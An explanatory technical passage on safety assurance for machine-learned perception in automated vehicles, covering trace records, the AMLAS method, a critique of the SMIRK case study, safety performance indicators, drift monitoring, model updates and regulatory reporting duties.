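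Labelling the failures can require simulation. If a monitor brakes and no collision follows, the log does not show whether braking was necessary, so someone has to simulate what would have happened without it. An unrealistic model of the other drivers could cause a needless stop to be labelled correct, and the analysis depends on these labels being right.

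## Keeping the record from safety goal to test result

By the end of validation, a team has dozens of numbers that depend on one another. If the company raises the car's top speed, the stopping distance grows, so the detector has to find a stopped vehicle from farther away. A trace record links each metric to the safety goal it was derived from and to its test results, so engineers can see what a change affects.

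### One row for each metric

Each row of the record needs the goal or requirement the metric serves, the target and the reasoning behind it, the assumptions, the dataset version, the result with its statistical bound, a status and an owner. The table shows an invented record for BMW's blocked-lane scenario. The radar and lidar have rows like the camera's, with the same results.

| Metric and target | Serves | Reasoning | Assumptions | Data | Result, with 95% bound | Status and owner |
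|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Failures to brake: at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter | Goal: do not hit stopped vehicles | 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, divided by encounters per hour and deaths per collision | One encounter per 50 hours; top speed 80 km/h | Track tests v5 | Bound 4.2 × 10⁻⁷, calculated from the three channels | Met; safety lead |
| 2. Vehicles the camera channel misses: at most 1 in 2,450 | Row 1 | Two of three equal channels must request braking | Channels fail independently | Track tests v5 | 0 in 8,000; bound 1 in 2,670 | Met; camera lead |
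| 3. Detection distance: at least 28 m | Row 2 | Stopping distance | Top speed 60 km/h; braking at 7 m/s² after half a second | Track tests v5 | Shortest 31 m | Met; camera lead |
| 4. Separate test encounters: at least 7,350 | Row 2 | Rule of three: 3 × 2,450 | Encounters are independent | Track tests v5 | 8,000 | Met; test lead |
| 5. Trailers among test vehicles: at least 5% | Row 2 | Their share on the road | Fleet log v3 is representative | Track tests v5 | 6% | Met; data lead |
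| 6. Needless braking requests from the camera channel: at most 1 in 1,000 situations | Goal: do not brake needlessly | The vote may brake needlessly in 3 situations in a million | Channels fail independently | Road recordings v2 | 2 in 10,000; bound 1 in 1,590 | Met; camera lead |

Every row has the status "met", but the results don't show that the safety goal is met, because row 1 assumes a top speed of 80 km/h and row 3 assumes 60. At 80 km/h the car needs about 46 metres to stop. If the car first detected the stopped vehicle at 31 metres, it would hit the vehicle at about 53 km/h. Rows 1, 2 and 3 have to go back to "open". A list of passed tests without their assumptions would not have revealed the problem.

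### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a method for building such a record for a learned component. It has six stages:

1. **Scoping.** The team decides which of the system's safety requirements the component has to help meet.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team translates these into measurable requirements on the model's performance and robustness.
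3. **Data.** The team writes data requirements, collects separate sets for development, internal testing and verification, and logs how it produced them.
4. **Learning.** Developers train the model and check it on the internal test set.
5. **Verification.** Testers check the model on data that had no influence on its development.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model and test it within the whole system.

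Each stage ends with a written argument that its result is good enough. If the model fails a requirement in verification, the team may have to go back to the training, the data or the requirement itself. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which adapts AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error, keeps this loop.

AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input from the system's safety engineers rather than deriving it, and the argument for the component includes an explicit assumption that this level is correct.

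### SMIRK, a safety case that anyone can check

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to an emergency braking system that they built for a driving simulator. They published the code, the images and all 34 documents that the method requires, so outsiders can follow each step from safety goal to test result.

SMIRK assists a driver on empty country roads, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h and with at most one pedestrian present. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, part of a "safety cage", then rejects any detection that looks unlike the training images.

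The system must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This system requirement covers two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else, and the team wrote numerical requirements for both. The table gives the results on the verification images.

| Requirement | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians within 80 m with an accuracy of 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
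| Miss at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| In 99% of sequences of five images, miss a pedestrian within 80 m at most once | 99.87% | 97.7% |

The component also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, and its largest error was 12.8 centimetres. It had to process ten images a second, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds.

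None of these targets traces to a tolerable rate of harm. The 93% comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, and the others come from earlier research. Borg and colleagues checked that 93% was workable for SMIRK, but the record doesn't show whether it is strict enough.

The meaning of "accuracy" also changed. The team divided correct detections by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a detector that found every pedestrian would have scored only 96.3%. The tested detector's recall within 80 metres was 99.9% without the cage and 98.0% with it. The mistake makes the detector look worse than it was, but it shows why a record should give each metric's formula as well as its name.

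### Broken links in the data requirements

SMIRK has 20 data requirements: seven on relevance, seven on completeness, three on balance and three on accuracy. For example, the data must include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, and each labelled box must contain the whole person.

A matrix links the data requirements to the requirements on the detector, but it omits the one that calls for both positive and negative examples. It links the 7% limit on misses only to the data requirement on types of pedestrian, not to the one on partly hidden people. It also marks the requirement on sequences as unrelated to the data, although testers need unbroken runs of images to check it.

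Another requirement is that the data include every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain. The whole dataset includes all eight of the simulator's human figures, but the development set has only three, two men and a woman, with no child or road worker. Keeping some figures for the final test was sensible because it shows how the detector handles people it hasn't seen, but the requirement should have specified which set it applied to.

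### Targets that SMIRK missed

On its own, the detector exceeded the limit on false positives. About half of the 330 false positives were pyramids, and the other half were children whose predicted boxes overlapped too little with the true ones. The cage, which Borg and colleagues had planned from the start, rejected all the pyramids. They reasonably argue that the remaining cases, mostly distant children, are harmless because braking for a child is correct.

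However, the cage also rejected real pedestrians. Misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927, and most of the increase came from one pedestrian figure.

| Group in the verification images | Misses, detector alone | Misses with cage | Miss rate with cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 | 0.1% |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 6.4% |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 3.8% |
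| People at the edge of the image | 165 | 226 | 22% |

Nearly all the child's misses were beyond 80 metres, where no target applies. The construction worker's misses are more serious. The published counts imply that all 2,546 extra misses were within 50 metres. Each pedestrian figure appears in the same 616 scenarios, which contain about 29,000 images of it at that range, so the worker's miss rate is about 8.8%. This is above the 7% limit, although the average of 3.2% is well below it. Under a robustness requirement, the component must identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

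The likely reason is that the cage's network was trained without any images of construction workers. In operation, the cage also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so a single wrong rejection could prevent braking altogether. SMIRK braked in all four system tests that included the worker, but a system that failed to brake for one worker in 26 would still pass all four about 86% of the time. Borg and colleagues examined children as the most troublesome group, and their log of known errors does not include the worker.

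The log covers people at the edge of the image, who are partly out of view. Borg and colleagues say the detector's misses here are expected, because hidden pedestrians are known to be hard to detect. That doesn't make the misses acceptable, since a person who has just come into view at close range may be the one who most needs the car to brake.

With the cage, SMIRK also fails its requirement that at most 1% of sequences contain too many misses. The observed share of such sequences was 2.3%, but the team tested against a limit of 3% and recorded a pass. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* gives no reason for the looser limit. An April 2022 version of the paper already contains both limits and the result, so it does not show whether the team chose 3% before or after the test.

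In the system tests, SMIRK began braking in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and hit the pedestrian at 15.99. If the car had braked as hard as it did in the other collision, it would have slowed to about 12. Both tests count as passes because the requirement is only to start braking, but someone should find out why the car hardly slowed in the first case.

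### What simulated data leaves unproved

SMIRK's verification set has over 200,000 images, but they show only three people, so a statistical bound that treated the images as independent would be far too narrow. Because the simulator supplies the exact position of every pedestrian, SMIRK meets its label accuracy requirements automatically, and the results contain no evidence about the accuracy of human labels.

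SMIRK's tests are least realistic for false positives. The simulated scenes contain only what a script puts there, and the only objects the detector could mistake for people were five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that every pedestrian had the same radar signature. We can learn little from SMIRK's false-positive rate about how often it would mistake signposts, deer or mailboxes on a real country road for people.

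Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to carry over to a real car, but they expect the data and deployment stages to change most. In earlier work, they found that nearly identical tests could give considerably different results in two simulators. Hawkins and colleagues advise teams to record the simulator's configuration and note that the simulator may need its own approval process.

### How an assurance argument carries the numbers

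A trace record shows which numbers are connected, and an assurance argument explains why one supports another. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence such as a test result establishes facts, and an argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

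In the blocked-lane record, the top claim is that the car fails to brake in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters. The evidence is 8,000 track tests without a miss, which give each channel an upper bound of 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. The connecting rule is a calculation:

P(vote fails) ≈ 3p² = 3 × (3.7 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻⁷

The calculation holds only if the channels fail independently, so the argument needs a separate claim, with its own evidence, that they do.

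*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called Assurance 2.0, which has a dedicated type of step for such calculations. It also adds defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. One defeater here is that fog could blind the camera and lidar together. The team must either answer each defeater with evidence or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk.

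SMIRK's argument includes no such calculation, so a reviewer who accepts every step learns that the detector met its targets but not how often the car would hit someone.

The argument is most useful if the team builds it during development. Chen and colleagues observe that teams sometimes write one afterwards to document decisions they have already made. Lee and colleagues propose software that updates the argument after every design change or test, so that each risk stays linked to its safeguards and test results.

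### What to do when a result misses its target

A team can retrain the model, restrict where the system operates, add a safeguard, or escalate the problem to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. The table applies these four options to SMIRK's construction worker.

| Response | For the construction worker | What the team then has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | Add images of road workers to the cage's training set | The result on worker figures that the developers have not used |
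| Restrict | Turn SMIRK off near roadworks | Whether the car recognises roadworks, and how it handles workers elsewhere |
| Add a safeguard | Let a thermal camera overrule the cage | Needless braking for animals and other warm objects |
| Escalate | Ask whether another system in the car can cover these misses | Every target that changes as a result |

Retraining is the natural choice here because the probable cause is a gap in the training images. Restriction suits conditions the car can recognise reliably, such as high speed. Escalation is necessary if the model team has no remedy of its own, or if its remedy would use up another team's share of the tolerable risk.

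Whichever response the team chooses, it has to retest every related metric, because improving one can worsen another. SMIRK's safety cage cut false positives by a factor of 14 but increased misses within 50 metres by a factor of 18.

### Why a lower target needs a new derivation

If the team changes a target instead, it also has to change something else in the calculation that produced it. Suppose the camera, radar and lidar channels in the blocked-lane record each missed one vehicle in 1,200, and the team relaxed each channel's target from one in 2,450 to one in 1,000. All three channels would pass, but the vote could then fail in 3 × 10⁻⁶ of encounters, six times what the safety goal allows.

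Sometimes the team has good reason to loosen a target after a failed test. If new fleet data showed that cars meet a blocked lane every 300 hours instead of every 50, the same budget of deaths would allow 3 × 10⁻⁶ failures per encounter, and one miss in 1,000 would be enough. The fleet data would justify the new target, and the data would be just as valid if the channels had passed.

A test is worthless if its target was chosen to fit the result, because the model could not have failed it. People look harder for reasons to relax a target after a failure than after a success, so someone outside the model team should review the derivation of the new target. The record should keep the old target, the failed result and the reason for the change. If the model team had any part in choosing the new target, the team should confirm the result on new data.

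A team can't do any of this for a target that was never derived. If SMIRK had scored 91%, its developers would have had no calculation to show whether that was safe.

### How records decay in practice

In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) studied what happens to requirements as products change. "Requirements debt" is their term for requirements that have become incomplete, inconsistent or out of date, and that someone will have to repair later. Between March and June 2025 they interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers, mostly in the Swedish car industry, for about an hour each. They say the practitioners came from 13 companies, but they list only 11.

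They describe several ways in which the links break:

- **Semantic drift:** the model changes with retraining, and the written requirement no longer describes what it does.
- **Validation backlog:** new software arrives faster than testers can check it.
- **Calibration debt:** engineers install a better sensor without recalibrating the software that combines it with the others.
- **Assurance lag:** the hazard analysis and safety evidence still describe an earlier design.
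- **Traceability gaps:** a change in one requirement never reaches the models, tests or regional versions that depend on it.

The invented record has this kind of traceability gap because row 1 reflects the new top speed but row 3 does not. One machine learning engineer told Saeeda and Abraham that the main requirement was for any regression to be "justified by an improvement somewhere else". This rule is reasonable for comparing models, but a team that applied it to a safety record could use better detection of cars to justify worse detection of pedestrians.

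The study is useful as a list of problems to look for. It doesn't show how common each problem is or whether any has caused an accident. Many of the quotations describe only a change, such as the arrival of new sensors, and Saeeda and Abraham make the link to debt themselves.

They recommend a debt register of all postponed checks, and version numbers that connect requirements, data and models. A simple script can use those numbers to reopen any row whose result came from an outdated model or dataset, both before and after release. The team should also store each shared number in only one place. If rows 1 and 3 had taken the top speed from the same entry, the change to 80 km/h would have reopened both. If SMIRK's test program had read its limit from the written requirement, it would have reported 2.3% as a failure.

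## Watching the metrics in operation and after changes

After release, developers can check the assumptions in the trace record against data from the fleet. If 10,000 cars each drive themselves for an hour a day, they meet about 200 blocked lanes a day at the assumed rate of one every 50 hours. A rise to one every 40 hours would show up within a day or two, and would use 25% more of the budget for deaths. Misses are much harder to count, because nobody labels the vehicles that the cars pass. If all three channels miss a stopped vehicle and the car avoids it by luck, the log contains nothing unusual.

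### Stand-ins for missing labels

The team can replace some development metrics with events that the car can record by itself.

| Development metric | Stand-in from the fleet | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles the camera channel misses | Vehicles that radar and lidar detect and the camera does not | Vehicles that another channel misses too |
| Detection distance | Distance at which each channel first reported a vehicle that all three later confirmed | Vehicles that some channel never confirmed |
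| Needless braking requests | Requests that neither of the other channels supports | Phantom objects that two channels report |
| Failures to brake | Collisions, and very late or very hard braking | Failures that did no harm because another driver reacted |

Detection distance is the metric that carries over best from development to operation. Once the car is close to a stopped vehicle, all three channels usually detect it, and software can search back through the recording to find when each channel first did.

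Disagreement between channels is a weaker proxy. The three channels each miss 4 × 10⁻⁴ of stopped vehicles, and 1% of those misses are common to all three. If the common share rose to 10%, the car would fail to brake about nine times as often. But disagreements would fall by 9%, because fewer misses would affect one channel alone, and the indicator would look slightly better. The team therefore also needs people to label a random sample of recordings, without seeing what the channels reported.

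Near misses are the usual stand-in for collisions. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises United Nations working papers on vehicle rules, describes a test of two near-miss measures that the European Commission presented in October 2026. The test used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary drivers. When a random crash was compared with a random stretch of normal driving, distance to the vehicle ahead correctly rated the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time. Time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) did so 83.2% of the time. Normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most short gaps do not precede one, but a rise in short gaps across a fleet is still worth investigating. However, SHRP2 recorded human drivers, and an automated car that reacts faster might follow more closely without more risk.

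### An indicator with a threshold and a response

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires manufacturers to monitor safety performance indicators. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that the standard defines an indicator as a metric compared with a threshold, where a breach means that a particular claim in the safety case is false. A measure of how smoothly a car takes corners is not an indicator unless some safety claim depends on it. A safety claim can also be false without a breach, for example when misses shared by the channels increase.

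Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while leading indicators count events that tend to come before harm, such as unexpected activations of a fallback system. Lagging indicators alone do not satisfy UL 4600. According to *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020), the indicators should check the safety case's assumptions, the effect of its safeguards and the responses to faults.

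Here is how a team could derive a leading indicator from the camera channel's target:

1. **Claim.** The camera channel misses at most one stopped vehicle in 2,450.
2. **Metric.** Count the stopped vehicles that radar and lidar detect and the camera does not, after someone has checked the recordings.
3. **Observation period.** In 30 days, the fleet drives 300,000 hours and meets about 6,000 blocked lanes. A camera channel exactly at its limit would miss 2.4 of the vehicles on average.
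4. **Threshold.** Seven misses in 30 days. A channel at its limit would reach this by chance in about 1.3% of periods, or once in six years.
5. **Response.** Engineers look for a common cause within two days. Until they have one, the company reduces how much faster the car may drive than the neighbouring lane.

The threshold is a compromise between detecting problems quickly and avoiding false alarms. If the miss rate rose to twice its limit, the indicator would have a 22% chance of a breach in any one period, so the team would wait four or five months for one on average. A threshold of four would react sooner, but a channel with a miss rate at the limit would reach it in nearly a quarter of periods.

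Ratiu and colleagues list responses of increasing severity, from slowing the cars down, to keeping them out of certain areas, to grounding the fleet. The company should choose among these before release, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a breach. A larger fleet needs a faster response because its cars meet more blocked lanes while the engineers investigate.

Finding the cause can be difficult. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, altered 1,996 recorded drives with seven kinds of disturbance, such as fog and motion blur, and trained a program to identify the disturbance from the driving system's later signals. It was right about 30% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common answer. The car should therefore save the raw sensor data around each event as well as what the driving system computed from it.

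Ratiu and colleagues also propose indicators for evaluating the safety indicators. If a collision happens and no leading indicator was breached beforehand, the set is incomplete, and the team has to add to it.

### How long a doubled failure rate stays hidden

Suppose the safety case allows one failure in 100,000 hours, and a change in the world then doubles the failure rate. In 1.24 million fleet hours, the team would expect 12.4 failures at the old rate and 24.8 at the new one. If failures occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of 19 or more is just under 5% at the old rate and 90% at the new one. A team that accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of noticing the doubling therefore has to wait for 1.24 million fleet hours.

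The table applies the same two conditions to other increases. The fleet drives 10,000 hours a day.

| Failures become more frequent by a factor of | Alarm at | Fleet hours needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 54 failures | 4.24 million | 14 months |
| 2 | 19 failures | 1.24 million | 4 months |
| 3 | 8 failures | 390,000 | 39 days |
| 10 | 3 failures | 53,000 | 5 days |

During the four months, the doubling causes about 12 extra failures. The wait is longer if the change comes partway through an observation period, because the earlier, normal weeks dilute it. Running totals that give recent failures more weight reduce this delay. The 5% also applies to each indicator separately, so a team watching many indicators needs stricter thresholds, as it does when testing many conditions.

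For rarer failures, a doubling in the rate takes proportionally longer to detect. BMW's limit for the blocked lane works out to one failure in 100 million hours, and this fleet would need about 340 years to detect a doubling. Such targets can be monitored only through leading indicators. If late detections happen once in 1,000 hours, detecting a doubling takes only 12,400 fleet hours, or a little over a day. The team still needs evidence, perhaps from its simulation, that late detections and failures to brake increase together.

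### CUBICS: a separate estimate for each situation

A single failure rate for the whole fleet can also hide a change that affects only one kind of weather. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and estimates a component's reliability in each. The data can come from shadow mode, in which a component processes live sensor data but does not control the vehicle.

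Each estimate starts out almost completely uncertain, and each success or failure updates it. The method does this with Subjective Logic, which Herd and Burton also used for traffic signs. When it is uncertain which situation the car is in, the method splits the evidence between the possible situations. With an 80% probability of rain, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of one in dry weather. The method also estimates how often each situation occurs and uses these estimates as weights to calculate the component's overall reliability.

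In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true rates over 5,000 cycles. Herd and colleagues then applied the method to a YOLOv12 detector and 10,000 labelled images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset. The table gives their results for detecting people.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
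| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The overall figure doesn't show the result in fog. Herd and colleagues suggest improving the model where recall is clearly too low, and collecting more data where recall seems adequate but uncertain. They put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group, which seems wrong. If the 22 people are independent cases, detecting only five of them shows with 95% confidence that recall is below 50%. The model needs improving in those conditions, and the company should not wait for more data before restricting the model.

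Weighting the situations by frequency gives the same overall recall, 65.3%, but with 21 times as much uncertainty on the method's own scale. This widens the 95% interval from about ±0.6 to ±2.8 percentage points. Herd and colleagues regard the narrower interval as overconfident, which it would be if the mix of weather on the road differed from that in the images. If the mix is the same, ordinary sampling theory gives about ±0.6 points with or without the division into situations, so the extra width is mostly caution built into the calculation.

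Splitting evidence between situations can bias the estimated failure rates, but none of these experiments measures that bias, because each case belonged to one known situation. Suppose a detector fails in 10% of cases in rain and 1% in dry weather, both equally common, and the car always assigns 80% probability to the correct weather. The estimates from the split counts would settle at about 8.2% for rain and 2.8% for dry weather. More data would make these wrong figures look more certain without correcting them. Herd and colleagues did deliberately move up to half of the clear-day evidence into other situations, and found that the estimates became more optimistic and more alike, especially in fog.

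The method is also slow to reflect drift because it never discounts old evidence, as the paper acknowledges. If a detector missed 1% of pedestrians in its first million recorded cases and 2% in the next 100,000, the cumulative estimate would be 1.09%, while an estimate from the latest 100,000 cases would be 2%. A team that uses CUBICS for monitoring should therefore keep a second estimate from recent data. The team also first needs a way to label its fleet's recordings, which, unlike BDD100K, don't come with labels.

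A car could use such estimates while driving to decide when to slow down or stop. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) calculate confidence in a parking system's detector from the current weather, light and speed. They also learn rules for operating limits from simulated runs. One rule excludes speeds above 44 km/h, while another allows speeds above 57 km/h in the same light unless the rain is very heavy. Engineers need to review such rules before a car uses them.

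### Why an update can be better on average and worse for someone

Teams usually correct drift by retraining the model, but this replaces the component they tested. The table shows invented results for two versions of a detector on the same 10,000 pedestrians.

| | Old version misses | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| 400 road workers | 8 (2%) | 48 (12%) |
| 9,600 other people | 192 (2%) | 102 (1.1%) |
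| Everyone | 200 (2%) | 150 (1.5%) |

The new version misses a quarter fewer people overall but misses six times as many road workers. The team would release it if they compared only the two averages, but a person-by-person comparison would reveal at least 40 workers whom the old version found and the new one does not.

The trace record shows what else to measure again. For a retrained camera model, the list includes:

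- misses in each condition that has its own target
- false alarms at the car's confidence threshold, because the same score may now mean something different
- how often the camera misses the same vehicles as the radar and lidar
- the slowest processing time on the car's own computer
- the planner and its checker together, since Terrosi and colleagues found that a better planner can make the pair worse

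Fleet data need the same care. As Ratiu and colleagues note, UL 4600 requires manufacturers to link indicator data to the version that produced it, and to consider whether a software update calls for new indicators. Frequent updates therefore leave little time to collect data on any one version. If the company in the earlier example releases a new model every month, each version drives 300,000 hours. For a failure expected once in 100,000 hours, those hours give a 90% chance of detecting a 3.5-fold increase, but a doubling would usually go unnoticed. Most of the evidence for each release therefore has to come from tests done beforehand.

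### Re-running the evidence for a driverless train

Railway companies traditionally update safety software only every few months or years because each reassessment takes so long. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, expect a learned obstacle detector to need changes more often, whenever monitoring finds anomalies, the surroundings change, or new laws require new tests. They outline a process, developed at Siemens for a driverless regional train, that repeats the safety work for each new model.

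The new model first has to meet its targets on test data. Engineers then combine it with the conventional software, test the two together in simulation, and repeat the tests with the real computer and sensors. Next, the model runs on a train in shadow mode, and only then controls the train, at first on test tracks. Engineers add the results of each stage to the safety case, and independent assessors examine it before the model goes into service. In service, the train monitors for unfamiliar conditions, switches to a safe state if it detects any, and records data for the next version.

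Shadow mode works well for comparing the old and new models because both process the same scenes. People need to label only the scenes where the two disagree, which are a small share if the models are similar. The comparison does not reveal obstacles that both models miss, or what would have happened differently with the new model in control.

The paper is a plan and reports no results. Zeller and colleagues leave open which metrics to monitor in service and how assessors can reuse earlier results when only part of a system has changed. The answer to the second question largely determines whether the process is faster than the traditional one. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway AI, still describes such a process as something railways need.

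### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can settle part of the reassessment in advance. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another application, as long as it follows the plan. Under FDA guidance for AI devices, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them that includes acceptance criteria, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

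For example, a company might plan to retrain a model that finds collapsed lungs in chest X-rays so that it works with more makes of X-ray machine. The plan could require the lower 95% confidence bound on sensitivity (the medical term for recall) to be at least 0.90 for each make, measured on images from hospitals that contributed no training data. It could also set a similar limit on false alarms. If the sensitivity bound were 0.93 for four makes and 0.87 for the fifth, the company could not release the update under the plan, even if the average were high. The plan would not cover extending the model from adults to children.

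The company sets the criteria before it sees the result, but it can still choose them badly. If each version may be up to one percentage point worse than the one before, performance could fall ten points over ten updates without breaking the rule. A fixed minimum, or a comparison with the version that the FDA first authorised, prevents this.

Vehicle regulators are considering a looser arrangement, which the Netherlands proposed to a UN working group in October 2026. Carmakers would run an audited management system for AI, covering data, testing, changes and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this is meant to avoid a new approval for each model update. It would save a lot of work, but an audit of the process would not by itself reveal that the detector had become worse at finding road workers.

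### Reporting duties under UN rules

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, already requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones to the approval authority. A UN forum approved a broader set of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185, the version that governs vehicle approvals. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the new rules would take effect in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

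Under the draft global regulation on automated driving systems, manufacturers will have to monitor performance continuously and fit each vehicle with a recorder for safety-relevant data. They must also report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. GlobalAutoRegs says draft guidance contains reporting templates and thresholds for what counts as critical. These duties are important because the new rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and reports from the road than on tests with fixed pass marks.

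The definitions of reportable events leave gaps. One reportable event is a failure to reach a "mitigated risk condition" when necessary, for instance by stopping the car safely after a fault. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to revise this item, points out that the text does not require a report if the car stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic while stopping. A car that broke down and stopped on a level crossing might not be reportable. A manufacturer's own indicators should still include such stops.

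To tell from reports of single events whether a system is getting worse, the authority also needs to know how far the fleet drove and in what conditions. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from the British transport research company TRL, proposes a scheme that includes this exposure data. Operators would collect the data and manufacturers would calculate the indicators. The regulator would compare the results with conventional driving and develop the safety targets and thresholds, so no company would choose the threshold that decides whether its own cars stay on the road.

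In October 2026, the European Commission proposed amendments that include an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a plan is especially important for learned systems because every car with the same model has the same weaknesses, and a faulty update can reach all of them overnight.
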